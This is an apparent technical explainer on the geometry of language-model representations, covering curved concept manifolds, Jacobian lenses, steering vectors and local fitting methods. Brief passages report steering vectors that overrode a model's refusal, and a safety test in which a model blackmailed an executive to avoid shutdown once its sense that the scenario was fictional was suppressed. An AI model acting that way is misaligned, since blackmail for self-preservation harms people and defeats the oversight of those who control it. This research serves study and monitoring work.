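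A curve also lets the next layer compute a nonlinear function of a concept with a linear readout. Suppose a concept has a value *z* between 0 and 1. If the activation contains only *z*, an inner product can rise or fall with *z* but cannot peak in the middle. If the activation contains (*z*, *z*²), which traces a parabola, the readout direction (1, −1) gives *z* − *z*², which peaks at *z* = 0.5. Modell and colleagues make the same argument for higher powers, each of which adds a dimension in which the curve can bend.

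They also give conditions under which the shape of a curve matches the structure of the concept. Their first assumption is that values and representations correspond one to one, without jumps. This alone means that a cycle must become a closed loop and an interval an open curve. They then assume that, for values close together, the cosine between two representations depends only on the distance *d* between the values, and write it as $g(d^2)$. For vectors of length 1,

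$$\|\varphi(z) - \varphi(z')\|^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2,$$

because $g(0) = 1$. A small change in the value therefore moves the representation by $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times *d*, wherever on the curve it starts. Adding up small changes shows that distances *along the curve* are proportional to distances in the concept. Straight-line distances need not be. In the test on dates, distance along the loop had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between two dates. For colours, the support was weaker.

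But where would such a correspondence come from? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace it to the text that models learn from. They start with word embeddings, which give each word a vector based on which words occur near each other. The inner product of two vectors approximates how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict. Suppose this depends only on the number of months between two months, so that January and March have the same value as May and July. All twelve vectors then have the same length, and neighbouring months are separated by the same angle all the way round the year. It follows that a single rotation (possibly combined with a reflection) takes each month to the next, and that twelve repetitions bring January back to itself. With $\theta$ as the time of year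 expressed as an angle, the coordinates of a month must be waves:

$$a_1\cos\theta,\; a_1\sin\theta,\; a_2\cos 2\theta,\; a_2\sin 2\theta,\; \dots$$

The slowest pair of waves forms a circle, and the faster pairs add ripples like those Modell and colleagues saw in three dimensions. Quantities with two ends, such as historical years, produce open curves that also consist of waves. Linear probes can still decode the year from these curves, and each additional wave makes the decoding more precise.

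The proofs cover only word embeddings, but the predicted curves closely match those that Karkada and colleagues measured in large language models. The loop remained when they removed every sentence mentioning two months from the training text. They argue that many other words (perhaps "snow" or "harvest") also vary with the season, so the months' positions do not depend on how often months appear together.

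### The ratio of curved to straight distance

For any two activations *p* and *q*, the ratio of geodesic to chord, which was 1.38 for Monday and Thursday on the weekday circle, is

$$\rho(p, q) = \frac{d_{\text{geodesic}}(p, q)}{\|p - q\|}.$$

On a flat manifold without gaps or holes, the ratio is 1. Opposite points on a circle of radius *r* are $\pi r$ apart along the curve and $2r$ apart in a straight line, so the ratio for a half circle is $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. For an arc that turns through an angle $\theta$, it is $\theta / (2\sin(\theta/2))$. A ratio of 1.2 corresponds to an arc of about 118 degrees, and 1.5 to one of about 171 degrees.

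The ratio is computed between two points, so it does not give the curvature at any one point on the curve. For example, an L with legs of equal length has a ratio of 1.41 between its ends, even though it is straight except at the corner. A high ratio is therefore a reason for caution about a long chord, such as a difference of means, but it does not measure the linear range around either end.

*PersonaManifold* reports the ratio for 50,000 random pairs of personas in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The most common values lie between 1.15 and 1.25. About 60% of pairs exceed 1.2, and a quarter exceed 1.5. If these ratios are taken at face value, the chord between two personas often spans an arc of about a third of a circle, and sometimes almost half of one.

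Some evidence links these ratios to behaviour. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, the task was to tell which of two personas behaved more like a third. Geodesic distances gave the right answer in 68.2% of cases and straight-line distances in 62.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap was wider for the quarter of pairs with the highest ratios (70.6% against 58.9%) and narrower for the quarter with the lowest (65.2% against 63.8%).

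### How the measurement can create or hide a bend

Geodesics in a language model cannot be measured directly, so researchers usually estimate their length by linking each activation to its nearest neighbours and adding up the lengths of the links along the shortest chain between two points. This method can make a flat surface look curved. On a flat grid of unit squares with links only to the four nearest points, the shortest chain between opposite corners of a square has length 2, while the diagonal is 1.41. Linking each point to eight neighbours reduces the largest possible ratio of chain length to straight-line distance to 1.08.

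With few points in many dimensions, the chains have to zigzag more. *PersonaManifold* has about 2,000 personas on a manifold with an estimated 15 to 23 dimensions. In 20 dimensions, even a grid with two points per side would need more than a million points. The paper mentions checks on synthetic manifolds with known geodesics, and finds that differences in curvature between types of persona persist among personas in equally dense regions. That control addresses uneven sampling but not sparse sampling. The link lengths also give more weight to movement in rare directions, so the ratio reflects both bending and rescaling. I would therefore not read a typical value of 1.2 as a precise amount of curvature. The behavioural result is more robust, since distances along chains without the rescaling still reached 65.8%, compared with 62.1% for straight lines.

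Chains can also be too short, because one false link across a loop of dates can put two dates half a year apart a single step from each other. Modell and colleagues warn that such short-circuits cause enormous errors, and that researchers often have to prune the links by hand.

Noise has the opposite effect and makes the measured length too long. If activations lie at intervals of 1 along a straight line, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each of 100 other dimensions, neighbouring activations are about √(1 + 2) = 1.73 apart, so a chain from neighbour to neighbour is 73% too long. Links that span ten intervals cut the excess to about 1%, but on a real curve links that long might skip over the bends. Averaging many activations for each value of the concept, as Gurnee and colleagues did, avoids having to choose a link length, but it requires knowing the value in advance.

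Keeping only a few principal components also reduces noise, but it can remove real bends along with it. In the derivation by Karkada and colleagues, the waves have sizes close to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on if co-occurrence falls off slowly and exponentially with the interval. We can work out what a researcher would measure on such a loop of dates after keeping one, two or three pairs of waves:

| Pairs of waves kept | Dimensions | Ratio for dates half a year apart | Linear range at 10% error |
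|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.57 | 11.6 days |
| 2 | 4 | 2.22 | 7.3 days |
| 3 | 6 | 2.58 | 5.4 days |

A two-dimensional picture of the loop would thus overstate the linear range by a factor of two compared with the six-dimensional version. More waves would lengthen the path further, so neither figure means much without the number of dimensions. It isn't obvious how many dimensions to include. Modell and colleagues found that distances in their text embeddings matched a simple scale only when they kept just a few components, yet the discarded components often showed clear structure too.

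Projection can also exaggerate a bend. The helix has a curvature of 1/2 everywhere, but projected along its axis it becomes a circle with a curvature of 1, and points a full turn apart coincide.

### A model can have a circle and calculate without it

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out what month comes six months after August by adding ordinary numbers, rather than by going halfway round a circle of months. August is month 8, so the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February.

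The model combines the two inputs at the last token of the prompt, in the MLP of layer 18. The month circle is present at the token for "August", but probes do not reliably find a circle at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model has computed the sum. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a prompt about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying from month prompts into addition prompts produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never a month. Numbers are also represented on circles, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 units, so the calculation involves curves but not the month circle.

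Engels and colleagues changed the representation of the starting day at its own token, mostly in early layers. The effect on the answer is good evidence that later layers get the starting day from the circle, but the addition itself could happen elsewhere.

For line breaks, Gurnee and colleagues also found components that operate on the curve. Some attention heads multiply the activations by matrices that rotate the curve of character counts relative to a similar curve of line widths. Each count then lines up with a slightly larger width, so the head responds strongly when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they estimate the remaining space more precisely. If the counts and widths lay along a straight line instead, linear operations could only stretch or shift the values, and comparing a count with a width this way would not produce a peak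 at the right place.

Moving MolmoBot's activation along the arc, as if its wrist had already turned by some angle, made the robot turn the wrist the other way by about a third of a degree for each degree of the edit. When the edit was kept in place at every step, these corrections added up to roughly the full angle. The network evidently uses the arc as an estimate of the wrist's position, so even an edit that follows the curve can have the opposite effect to the one a researcher wants.

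## Directions computed from the network's Jacobian

The Jacobian predicts how the network will respond to a small change in activations along a curve, such as MolmoBot's wrist arc. The curve's shape does not show this. Computing the Jacobian requires no labelled examples or fitted curve.

### The Jacobian at one prompt

Let $h$ be the activation at one layer and token position in a given prompt. The remaining layers use $h$ to compute the final activation at the same position, and attention carries some of its information to later positions. The Jacobian $J$ of one of these final activations with respect to $h$ has almost 17 million entries in LLaMA-2 7B. For this activation in this prompt, a token $y$ with output vector $\gamma(y)$ has the readout direction $J^\top\gamma(y)$. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients in training, finds this direction in one backward pass without building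 $J$. Suppose $J$ triples the first entry of a small change to $h$ and leaves the second alone, and the token's output vector is (1, 1). The readout direction is then (3, 1), so a change of (0.1, 0) raises the token's score by 0.3 and a change of (0, 0.1) raises it by 0.1. Among all small changes of the same length, one along (3, 1) raises the score most. Ordinary text may never move the activation that way, because a readout direction need not be tangent to the activation manifold.

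### Power steering

*Power steering* uses the Jacobian $J$ from one layer to a later one to find the push that changes the later layer most, without reference to a token. Among vectors $v$ of length 1, the one that makes $Jv$ longest is the top *right singular vector* of $J$. The Jacobian multiplies the length of a push along the $i$-th right singular vector by the matching singular value $\sigma_i$. In the example above, the top right singular vector is (1, 0), with a singular value of 3. Power steering adds the top few of these vectors to activations as steering vectors.

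The method takes its name from power iteration, which finds the top singular vector without computing the full matrix. Power iteration multiplies a random vector by $J^\top J$, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each multiplication scales the component along the $i$-th singular vector by $\sigma_i^2$. If the two largest singular values are 3 and 2, and the starting vector has equal components along both singular vectors, five rounds reduce the second component to under 2% of the first.

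Vectors found this way have made Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, comply with a request that it otherwise refused. But the calculation doesn't identify a concept, so researchers have to add the vector and read the output to learn what it does. They also have to try both signs, since $v$ and $-v$ produce equally large changes. The ranking depends on how researchers measure length, so a change of coordinates can change which direction ranks first.

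### An exact linear map for a single input

The Jacobian predicts changes in the output, and multiplying it by the whole activation usually doesn't give the output itself. In the cat-and-happy model, one later part multiplies the two entries of the activation. At (5, 3), its output is 15 and its Jacobian is (3, 5), but the inner product of the Jacobian and the activation is 30.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, constructs matrices for which this multiplication does give the output. The method works because each nonlinear step in the models he studies combines a linear part with a nonlinear factor. The MLP in Llama 3 multiplies one linear function of the activation, entry by entry, by a nonlinear *gate*. Attention takes a weighted average of linear functions of the activations, with nonlinear weights, and normalization divides an activation by a measure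 of its own size. Golden runs the model on one input, freezes the gates, attention weights and normalization factors at the values they take there, and differentiates what is left. He calls the result the *detached Jacobian*, $J^+$. It consists of one matrix for each input token, and together the matrices turn the tokens' starting vectors $x_i^*$ into the final activation:

$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^+(x^*)\, x_i^*.$$

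For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the reconstructions differed from the real outputs of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models by about one part in a million, which is close to rounding error. The ordinary Jacobians did not reproduce the outputs.

In the cat-and-happy model, we can treat the second entry as the gate and freeze it at 3. The frozen map multiplies the first entry by 3 and ignores the second. The ordinary Jacobian starts from the known output of 15 and estimates the change from there:

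| Activation | Actual output | Estimate from the ordinary Jacobian | Frozen map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3) | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| (5.1, 3) | 15.3 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| (5, 3.1) | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15 |
| (5.1, 3.1) | 15.81 | 15.8 | 15.3 |

The frozen map gives the right output at its own input but misses any effect that a push has through the gate. Golden likewise expects the detached Jacobian to be extremely different a short distance away. He adds that this matters less for language models, because their inputs are always tokens and never the points between them. But steering does move activations to such in-between points, so the problem remains there. The title's "locally linear" therefore means linear at one input, not necessarily in the region around it. The image networks that inspired Golden's method are linear in both senses, because they use ReLUs and no added constants. Within a region where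 no ReLU switches on or off, one matrix both reproduces every output and predicts every change.

Exactness at one input is weak evidence of linearity, because for any nonzero input $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $yx^\top/(x^\top x)$ maps $x$ to $y$. The detached Jacobian is more interesting than that matrix because it retains the model's own weights. Golden found that a few singular vectors account for most of it, and that for the Marin prompt many of these vectors match tokens such as "bridge" and "most". In a pilot test, he computed the detached Jacobian for "The Golden Gate" at a middle layer and mixed its output into the activations for other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco".

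### From one relation to everything a model might say

Researchers average Jacobians to get a map that works for more than one input. In 2023, Hernandez and colleagues did this for one relation at a time, such as musicians and their instruments, taking the mean Jacobian over a handful of examples. The resulting map produced "trumpet" from the model's representation of Miles Davis. Their work is a forerunner of the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026.

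An average of this kind is a mean of tangent approximations. For example $i$, with subject vector $s_i$, object vector $o_i$ and Jacobian $J_i$, the approximation at a new subject $s$ is $o_i + J_i(s - s_i)$. The mean over all examples is $Ws + b$, where $W$ is the mean of the $J_i$ and $b$ is the mean of $o_i - J_i s_i$. This mean approximation will be accurate if the Jacobians are similar across examples and the map from subject to object curves little between them.

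The *Jacobian lens* applies the idea to everything the model might say. For each layer $\ell$, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $t$ is the position of the activation, and $t'$ is the position where its effect appears. The average runs over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, drawn from text like the model's training data. A passage of that length has 8,256 pairs of positions with $t' \ge t$, so up to about 8.3 million Jacobians go into a single matrix. (In the version for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the target is the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.)

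Jacobians are averaged over many prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with effects specific to that prompt. A push towards "spider" might mainly raise the score of "8" in a question about legs, or of "flies" in a question about food. These effects vary from text to text, so they tend to average out. If the push also makes the word "spider" itself more likely, immediately or later, that effect recurs across texts and remains in the average. Including later positions lets the lens detect words that the model might output eventually but not next.

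To read an activation, they multiply it by the averaged matrix, apply the model's usual normalization $\mathrm{norm}$, and score every token with the matrix $W_U$, whose rows are the output vectors:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Each token has one *lens vector* per layer, $J_\ell^\top\gamma(y)$, which is the mean of its single-prompt readout directions. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the older *logit lens*, which treats an intermediate activation as if it were the final one.

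*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face website, compares the two lenses on one prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", in the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues saw the intermediate results 21 and 42, and then the answer 49, reach the top of the readout at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5.

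The Jacobian lens multiplies an average slope by a whole activation, rather than by a change from a base point. Unlike the averaged map for a relation, it also has no constant $b$. We therefore shouldn't expect its scores to approximate the model's actual output. In fact, through most of the network, it predicts the next token worse than even the logit lens. The *tuned lens*, a linear map plus a constant trained to match the final prediction, predicts best. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues consider this difference an advantage of their method, because the tuned lens tends to show the final answer and skip the intermediate steps. On six sets of prompts with a known unspoken step, the Jacobian lens found that step more reliably than either of the other two lenses.

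### Swapping one concept for another

A readout can look convincing without having anything to do with the answer, so Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also used the lens vectors to change activations. To replace a concept $s$ with a concept $t$, they form a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ from the two lens vectors and compute the coordinates $c = V^\dagger h$, where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. These are the amounts of $v_s$ and $v_t$ that best reproduce $h$. They then exchange the two amounts:

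$$h' = h + V\big(\text{swap}(c) - c\big).$$

If an activation contains 4 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap leaves it with 1 unit of "spider" and 4 of "ant". Everything perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

Across 50 such prompts, each with one unspoken step, the swap put the intended new answer first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. This makes it less likely that the concept swap works by replacing the answer directly, as it could if the lens vector for "spider" already contained some of the vector for "8".

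Reusing a vector across tasks was harder. The researchers swapped countries, months, animals and number words in 16 kinds of prompt, such as those asking for a country's capital, language or continent. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the size of the swap. Countries worked best and numbers worst, and most failures occurred where the original concept had been only weakly present in the readout. Because these swaps are not very small, we can't infer from a derivative alone that they should work, so trials like these are needed.

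The lens vectors also help explain what a difference of means contains. For 90 prompts with an unspoken step, the researchers averaged the activations for each intermediate concept and subtracted the mean over all concepts. They split each resulting vector into a combination of 25 lens vectors, which accounted for roughly 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the lens part redirected 61% of answers, compared with 28% for swapping only the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when they held the activation's lens coordinates for the concept fixed, which suggests that later layers had been rebuilding the lens part from the remainder. Most of a difference-of-means vector may therefore contribute little to a given task, even when steering with the whole vector works.

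In a safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Its readouts included "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed the lens directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

These vectors miss some of the model's knowledge. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and was asked to name an author who wrote in the same language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish despite the swap. The line-breaking task gave a similar result. Asked how many characters a line contained, the model answered 46. After a swap that replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties, it answered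 65. When it only had to continue the text, no numbers appeared in the readout, and the same swap did not move the line break. If Sonnet 4.5 uses a curve of character counts like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lens does not detect it.

### Choices in the averaging, and the early layers

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues varied most of the lens's design choices on Sonnet 4.5. They tried taking the median instead of the mean, using the last layer as the target, counting only the same position or only later ones, and holding attention weights fixed while differentiating. The results were fairly consistent. Averaging over 10 passages was enough to beat the logit and tuned lenses, and more data brought modest gains.

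Even when the average is stable, the individual Jacobians vary so much in size that a few can dominate it. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the squared size of the Jacobian for every pair of positions in Qwen3-8B and found that a small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these large Jacobians linked a position to itself or to a near neighbour. Others involved a few positions that influenced, or responded to, many others. When they built the lens from only the largest 20% of pairs, the average number of layer and position combinations where the unspoken concept ranked in the top ten rose from 18.7 to 22.1. With only the largest 1%, it fell to 16.5. The full average evidently contains some noise, but also useful information outside its largest terms.

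In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly unintelligible. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest this may be because early layers do not yet contain anything the model could put into words, or because they contain it in a form that an average over so many later layers cannot recover.

The lens is also limited because each of its vectors belongs to a single token. "Prompt injection" therefore appears as two separate words, and a concept without a one-token name may not appear at all. The readout is an unordered list, so if it contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", it doesn't show how the three are connected. Some middle-layer readouts make no sense, for reasons nobody has established. The researchers recommend the lens for monitoring models but do not consider it sufficient, partly because a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the lens vectors, as line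 breaking does.

### When an averaged slope equals a fitted one

An average of local slopes would be easier to interpret if it were also the slope of the best straight approximation to the whole function. Yan and colleagues point out that for normally distributed activations it is, by an identity due to the statistician Charles Stein. Take a single number $h$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and density $p$. The derivative of the density is

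$$p'(h) = -\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,p(h).$$

If $f(h)p(h)$ goes to zero at both ends, integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \int f'(h)\,p(h)\,dh = -\int f(h)\,p'(h)\,dh = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(h)(h-\mu)]}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}.$$

The last expression is the slope of the least-squares line. For a vector $h$ with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the same argument gives $\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$, so the averaged Jacobian is the matrix of least-squares slopes.

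For example, let $f(h) = h^3$, where $h$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The slope at the mean is 0, so $h$ would appear to have no effect if the Jacobian were computed there. The slope at any $h$ is $3h^2$, which averages 3. The least-squares slope is the mean of $h^4$, which is also 3, as the identity requires. The best straight line is therefore $3h$, but it describes the function poorly, accounting for 9 of the 15 units of variance in $h^3$ and leaving 40% unexplained.

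Real activations need not be normal. Suppose they form two tight clusters at +1 and −1, as they might for a concept that is either present or absent. The local slope is close to 3 in both clusters, so the averaged slope is about 3. But $f$ is about 1 in one cluster and −1 in the other, so the least-squares slope is about 1. The averaged slope matches the tangents within the clusters, so it correctly predicts the effect of a small push there. The least-squares slope follows the chord between the clusters, so it predicts the effect of a jump from one to the other, which is what adding a difference of means is meant to produce. A line through the origin with the averaged slope predicts 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1, so its mean squared error is 4, four times that of always predicting 0.

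The Jacobian and a least-squares fit can disagree even when activations are normally distributed and the network is linear, because an output depends on activations at many positions. Suppose an output is $h + c$, where $c$ comes from another position and both have variance 1. The Jacobian with respect to $h$ is 1. If $h$ and $c$ have a correlation of 0.8, as they might when both reflect the same topic, the least-squares slope on $h$ alone is 1.8. The fitted slope includes the change in $c$ that tends to accompany a change in $h$, while the Jacobian gives only the effect of changing $h$ itself. A steering vector changes $h$ but not $c$, so the Jacobian is better for steering here, though the fitted slope is better for predicting the output from $h$ alone.

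Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues provide a partial test of Stein's identity in practice. To handle words of several tokens, such as "photosynthesis", they averaged activations from passages that stop just before a word would appear, subtracted the mean for other words, and multiplied by a slightly adjusted inverse of the covariance matrix. By the identity, the result should resemble the averaged gradient of the word's probability, though they acknowledge that the identity's assumptions do not hold exactly. On single-token concepts, the new vectors still performed about as well as the lens vectors in both reading and swapping. The new vectors sometimes skipped to the answer, as the tuned lens does, a fault one might expect from a method based on correlations.

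Yan and colleagues also measured how far Qwen3-8B departs from the ideal case at each layer, using two errors: what remains after the best linear fit, and the difference between the fitted slopes and the averaged Jacobian. Both errors were smaller in layers closer to the target, and Yan and colleagues attribute the lens's failure in early layers to the larger errors there. Some decrease is expected because fewer nonlinear steps remain, and the measurements do not rule out that early layers also contain less information for the lens to read. The paper also adds the squares of the two errors, which is questionable because one is an error in the output and the other is a difference between slopes. Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

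### What an average of tangents can predict

A tangent becomes more accurate as the push gets smaller, but an averaged tangent does not. For $f(h) = h^3$ and normal activations, the averaged slope of 3 predicts that a push of 0.1 will always raise the output by 0.3:

| Base point | Local slope | Actual change | Change predicted by the averaged slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.331 | 0.3 |
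| 2 | 12 | 1.261 | 0.3 |

At 2, the prediction is about four times too small, even for a push of 0.001 or less. At 1, it is good because the local slope there happens to equal the average. A linear range is a distance from a particular base point, and an average over many base points is not tied to any one of them, so anyone who quotes a linear range for a lens vector has to name the starting activation.

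An average can also hide a sudden jump. In one experiment, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues replaced the input vector for a country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors, and increased the second country's share from 0 to 1. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from the first country towards the second as the share increased. In layers from about 38% of the way through the network onwards, it stayed close to the first country and then switched abruptly to the second. If we record the activation's position between the two countries as a number from 0 to 1, its average slope over the whole range is 1 whether it moves steadily or jumps, but with a jump the slope is close to 0 almost everywhere and very large at the threshold.

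If a push raises a token's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero even though it changes the score in every context. The Jacobian lens works as well as it does because many effects on the model's output recur across texts. One backward pass gives the token's readout direction in a particular text, which can be compared with the lens vector to check whether the effects recur there. If the two directions differ greatly, the lens vector poorly predicts the effects of small pushes at that activation.

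## Directions fitted to a neighbourhood of activations

A Jacobian describes how later layers respond to a small change in the activations. Researchers can find the directions in which the activations themselves vary near a base point by fitting a flat approximation to a sample of nearby activations, without computing derivatives.

### A tangent from nearby points

The standard method is local principal component analysis. One chooses a neighbourhood of the base point, subtracts the mean of its activations, and keeps the leading principal component for a curve or the leading two for a surface. For example, the points at angles of −0.2, 0 and 0.2 radians on a circle of radius 1 are (0.980, −0.199), (1, 0) and (0.980, 0.199), with a mean of (0.987, 0). They vary far more in the second coordinate than in the first, so the leading component is (0, 1), the tangent at (1, 0).

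A neighbourhood can also consist of a model's possible responses to one prompt. *DimSteer* (2026), a writing tool, samples 30 completions and averages the layer 21 activations over each. It then offers the three leading components of those 30 averages as steering axes. In a separate evaluation, human raters judged that texts from the two ends of an axis matched their labels in 75.6% of ratings. The components are only the directions of greatest variation, so someone still has to interpret each one.

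*Curveball Steering* splits the activations that lack a concept into clusters and computes a steering vector for each. These vectors differed substantially from the one for the whole dataset. Some of the difference may be noise, because each cluster's average uses fewer examples.

### How wide the neighbourhood should be

Suppose the neighbourhood is an arc that extends a distance $w$ along the unit circle on either side of the base point. Its ends are $1 - \cos w$ away from the tangent, which is 0.02 for a half-width of 0.2 and 0.46 for a half-width of 1. But narrow arcs contain fewer points, and noise then has more influence on the fitted direction. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $m$ dimensions perpendicular to the tangent, it tilts the estimate by an angle $\theta$ of roughly

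$$\tan\theta \approx \frac{\sigma\sqrt{m}}{s\sqrt{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of points and $s$ is the standard deviation of their positions along the tangent. Narrowing the arc reduces both $N$ and $s$. The table assumes 100 activations per unit of distance, $\sigma = 0.02$ and $m = 100$. The last column gives the tilt from curvature alone when all the points lie on one side of the base point, as they do at the end of an open curve.

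| Half-width | Gap at the ends | Points | Tilt from noise | Tilt if points lie on one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 20 | 38° | 3° |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 40 | 15° | 6° |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 100 | 4° | 14° |
| 1 | 0.46 | 200 | 2° | 29° |

When the fitted points lie on both sides of the activation, the widest arc gives the best direction because the bends on the two sides cancel. The curve still bends away from the tangent quickly, so an accurate direction does not imply a long linear range.

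Kaslovsky and Meyer (2011), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation*, bound the tilt for a surface of any dimension $d$. Points spread evenly over a neighbourhood of radius $r$ have a variance of $v = r^2/(d+2)$ along each tangent direction. The bound holds only while this variance exceeds the combined effect of bending and noise:

$$v > \frac{\mathcal{K}}{2(d+4)}\,v^2 + \sigma^2\big(\sqrt{m}+\sqrt{d}\big).$$

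Here $\mathcal{K}$ measures curvature. The first term on the right comes from bending and the second from noise. In the circle example, a radius of 0.1 gives a variance of 0.0033 and a noise term of 0.0044, so there is no guarantee. A radius of 0.2 raises the variance to 0.013, which is enough for the guarantee to hold. If noise and curvature are both large, no radius works, because a neighbourhood wide enough for its variance to exceed the noise term bends too much.

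For noiseless data, *Tangent space estimation for smooth embeddings of Riemannian manifolds* (2012) shows that the width should be inversely proportional to the curvature, as the linear range is. *Principal Curvatures Estimation with Applications to Single Cell Data* (2025) chooses a width at each point of a surface by taking the largest radius at which the two leading components still explain a set share of the variance. On a noiseless circle, with one component and a threshold of 99%, this rule gives a half-width of about 0.39. With the noise in the table, however, the share never exceeds about 82%, so no width would qualify. *Manifold Diffusion Geometry* (2024) discusses the trade-off that comes with any sharp-edged neighbourhood, and proposes an estimator that doesn't require choosing a width.

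### A mixture of factor analyzers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fit thousands of neighbourhoods at once, without labels or chosen base points. They use a *mixture of factor analyzers*, a statistical model that divides activation space into $K$ overlapping regions. An activation $x$ from region $k$ has the form

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon.$$

The vector $\mu_k$ is the region's centre. The columns of $W_k$ are its local directions, ten per region in the main experiments, and the entries of $z$ are the normally distributed amounts of each direction. The noise $\epsilon$ is independent in each entry, and all regions share its diagonal covariance matrix $\Psi$. Each region is therefore a Gaussian cloud with covariance $C_k = W_k W_k^\top + \Psi$, elongated along its local directions.

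Because the clouds overlap, an activation can belong partly to several of them. If region $k$ accounts for a share $\pi_k$ of all activations, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that $x$ came from it:

$$R_k(x) = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_k, C_k)}{\sum_i \pi_i\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_i, C_i)}.$$

The model also estimates the local coordinates $z$, allowing for noise. With a single local direction $w$ and noise variance $\psi$ in every entry of the activation, the estimate is $w^\top(x-\mu)/(\psi + \|w\|^2)$. If $w$ has length 2, $\psi$ is 1 and the activation lies 3 units from the centre $\mu$ along $w$, the estimate is 6/5 = 1.2. The local direction then accounts for 2.4 of the 3 units, and the model treats the remaining 0.6 as noise.

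To fit the mixture, Shafran and colleagues first cluster a sample of activations with k-means, which places centres so that points are close to their nearest centre. They start the local directions at random, then use gradient descent to adjust all the parameters to make the observed activations as probable as possible. They trained 12 mixtures, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, on 100 million activations each from two layers of Llama 3.1 8B and two of Gemma 2 2B.

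A centre usually represents a topic or a particular word, and the local directions represent variation within it. Moving activations towards the centre of one Llama region raises the scores of "Superman", "Batman" and "Gotham". One of its local directions favours "Superman" and "Clark", and another favours "Joker" and "Commissioner". A narrower region covers the word "National". Its centre favours continuations such as "Institute" and "Museum", while one local direction favours "League" and "Hockey". Rotating the columns of $W_k$ among themselves leaves $C_k$ unchanged, so the data determine only the subspace that the local directions span, not the individual directions.

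Broader concepts span several regions. A language model judged that 61% of 670 regions shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. Regions that tiled curved manifolds would produce this result, but so would separate clusters of related topics.

### Localization and steering against sparse autoencoders

Localization tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that carries one piece of information the model uses. Changing that part should change the model's answer accordingly. Shafran and colleagues used two benchmarks: RAVEL, which concerns facts about an entity, such as a city's continent, country or language, and MCQA, which concerns the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. For both the mixtures and the sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a mask trained with labels selected the relevant components. The table also includes ordinary PCA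 and DAS, a method that uses labels to learn one set of directions for all inputs. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent for Gemma, then Llama.

| Task | SAE | PCA | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 / 70.6 | 70.0 / 74.0 | 85.7 / 81.6 | 84.2 / 81.1 |
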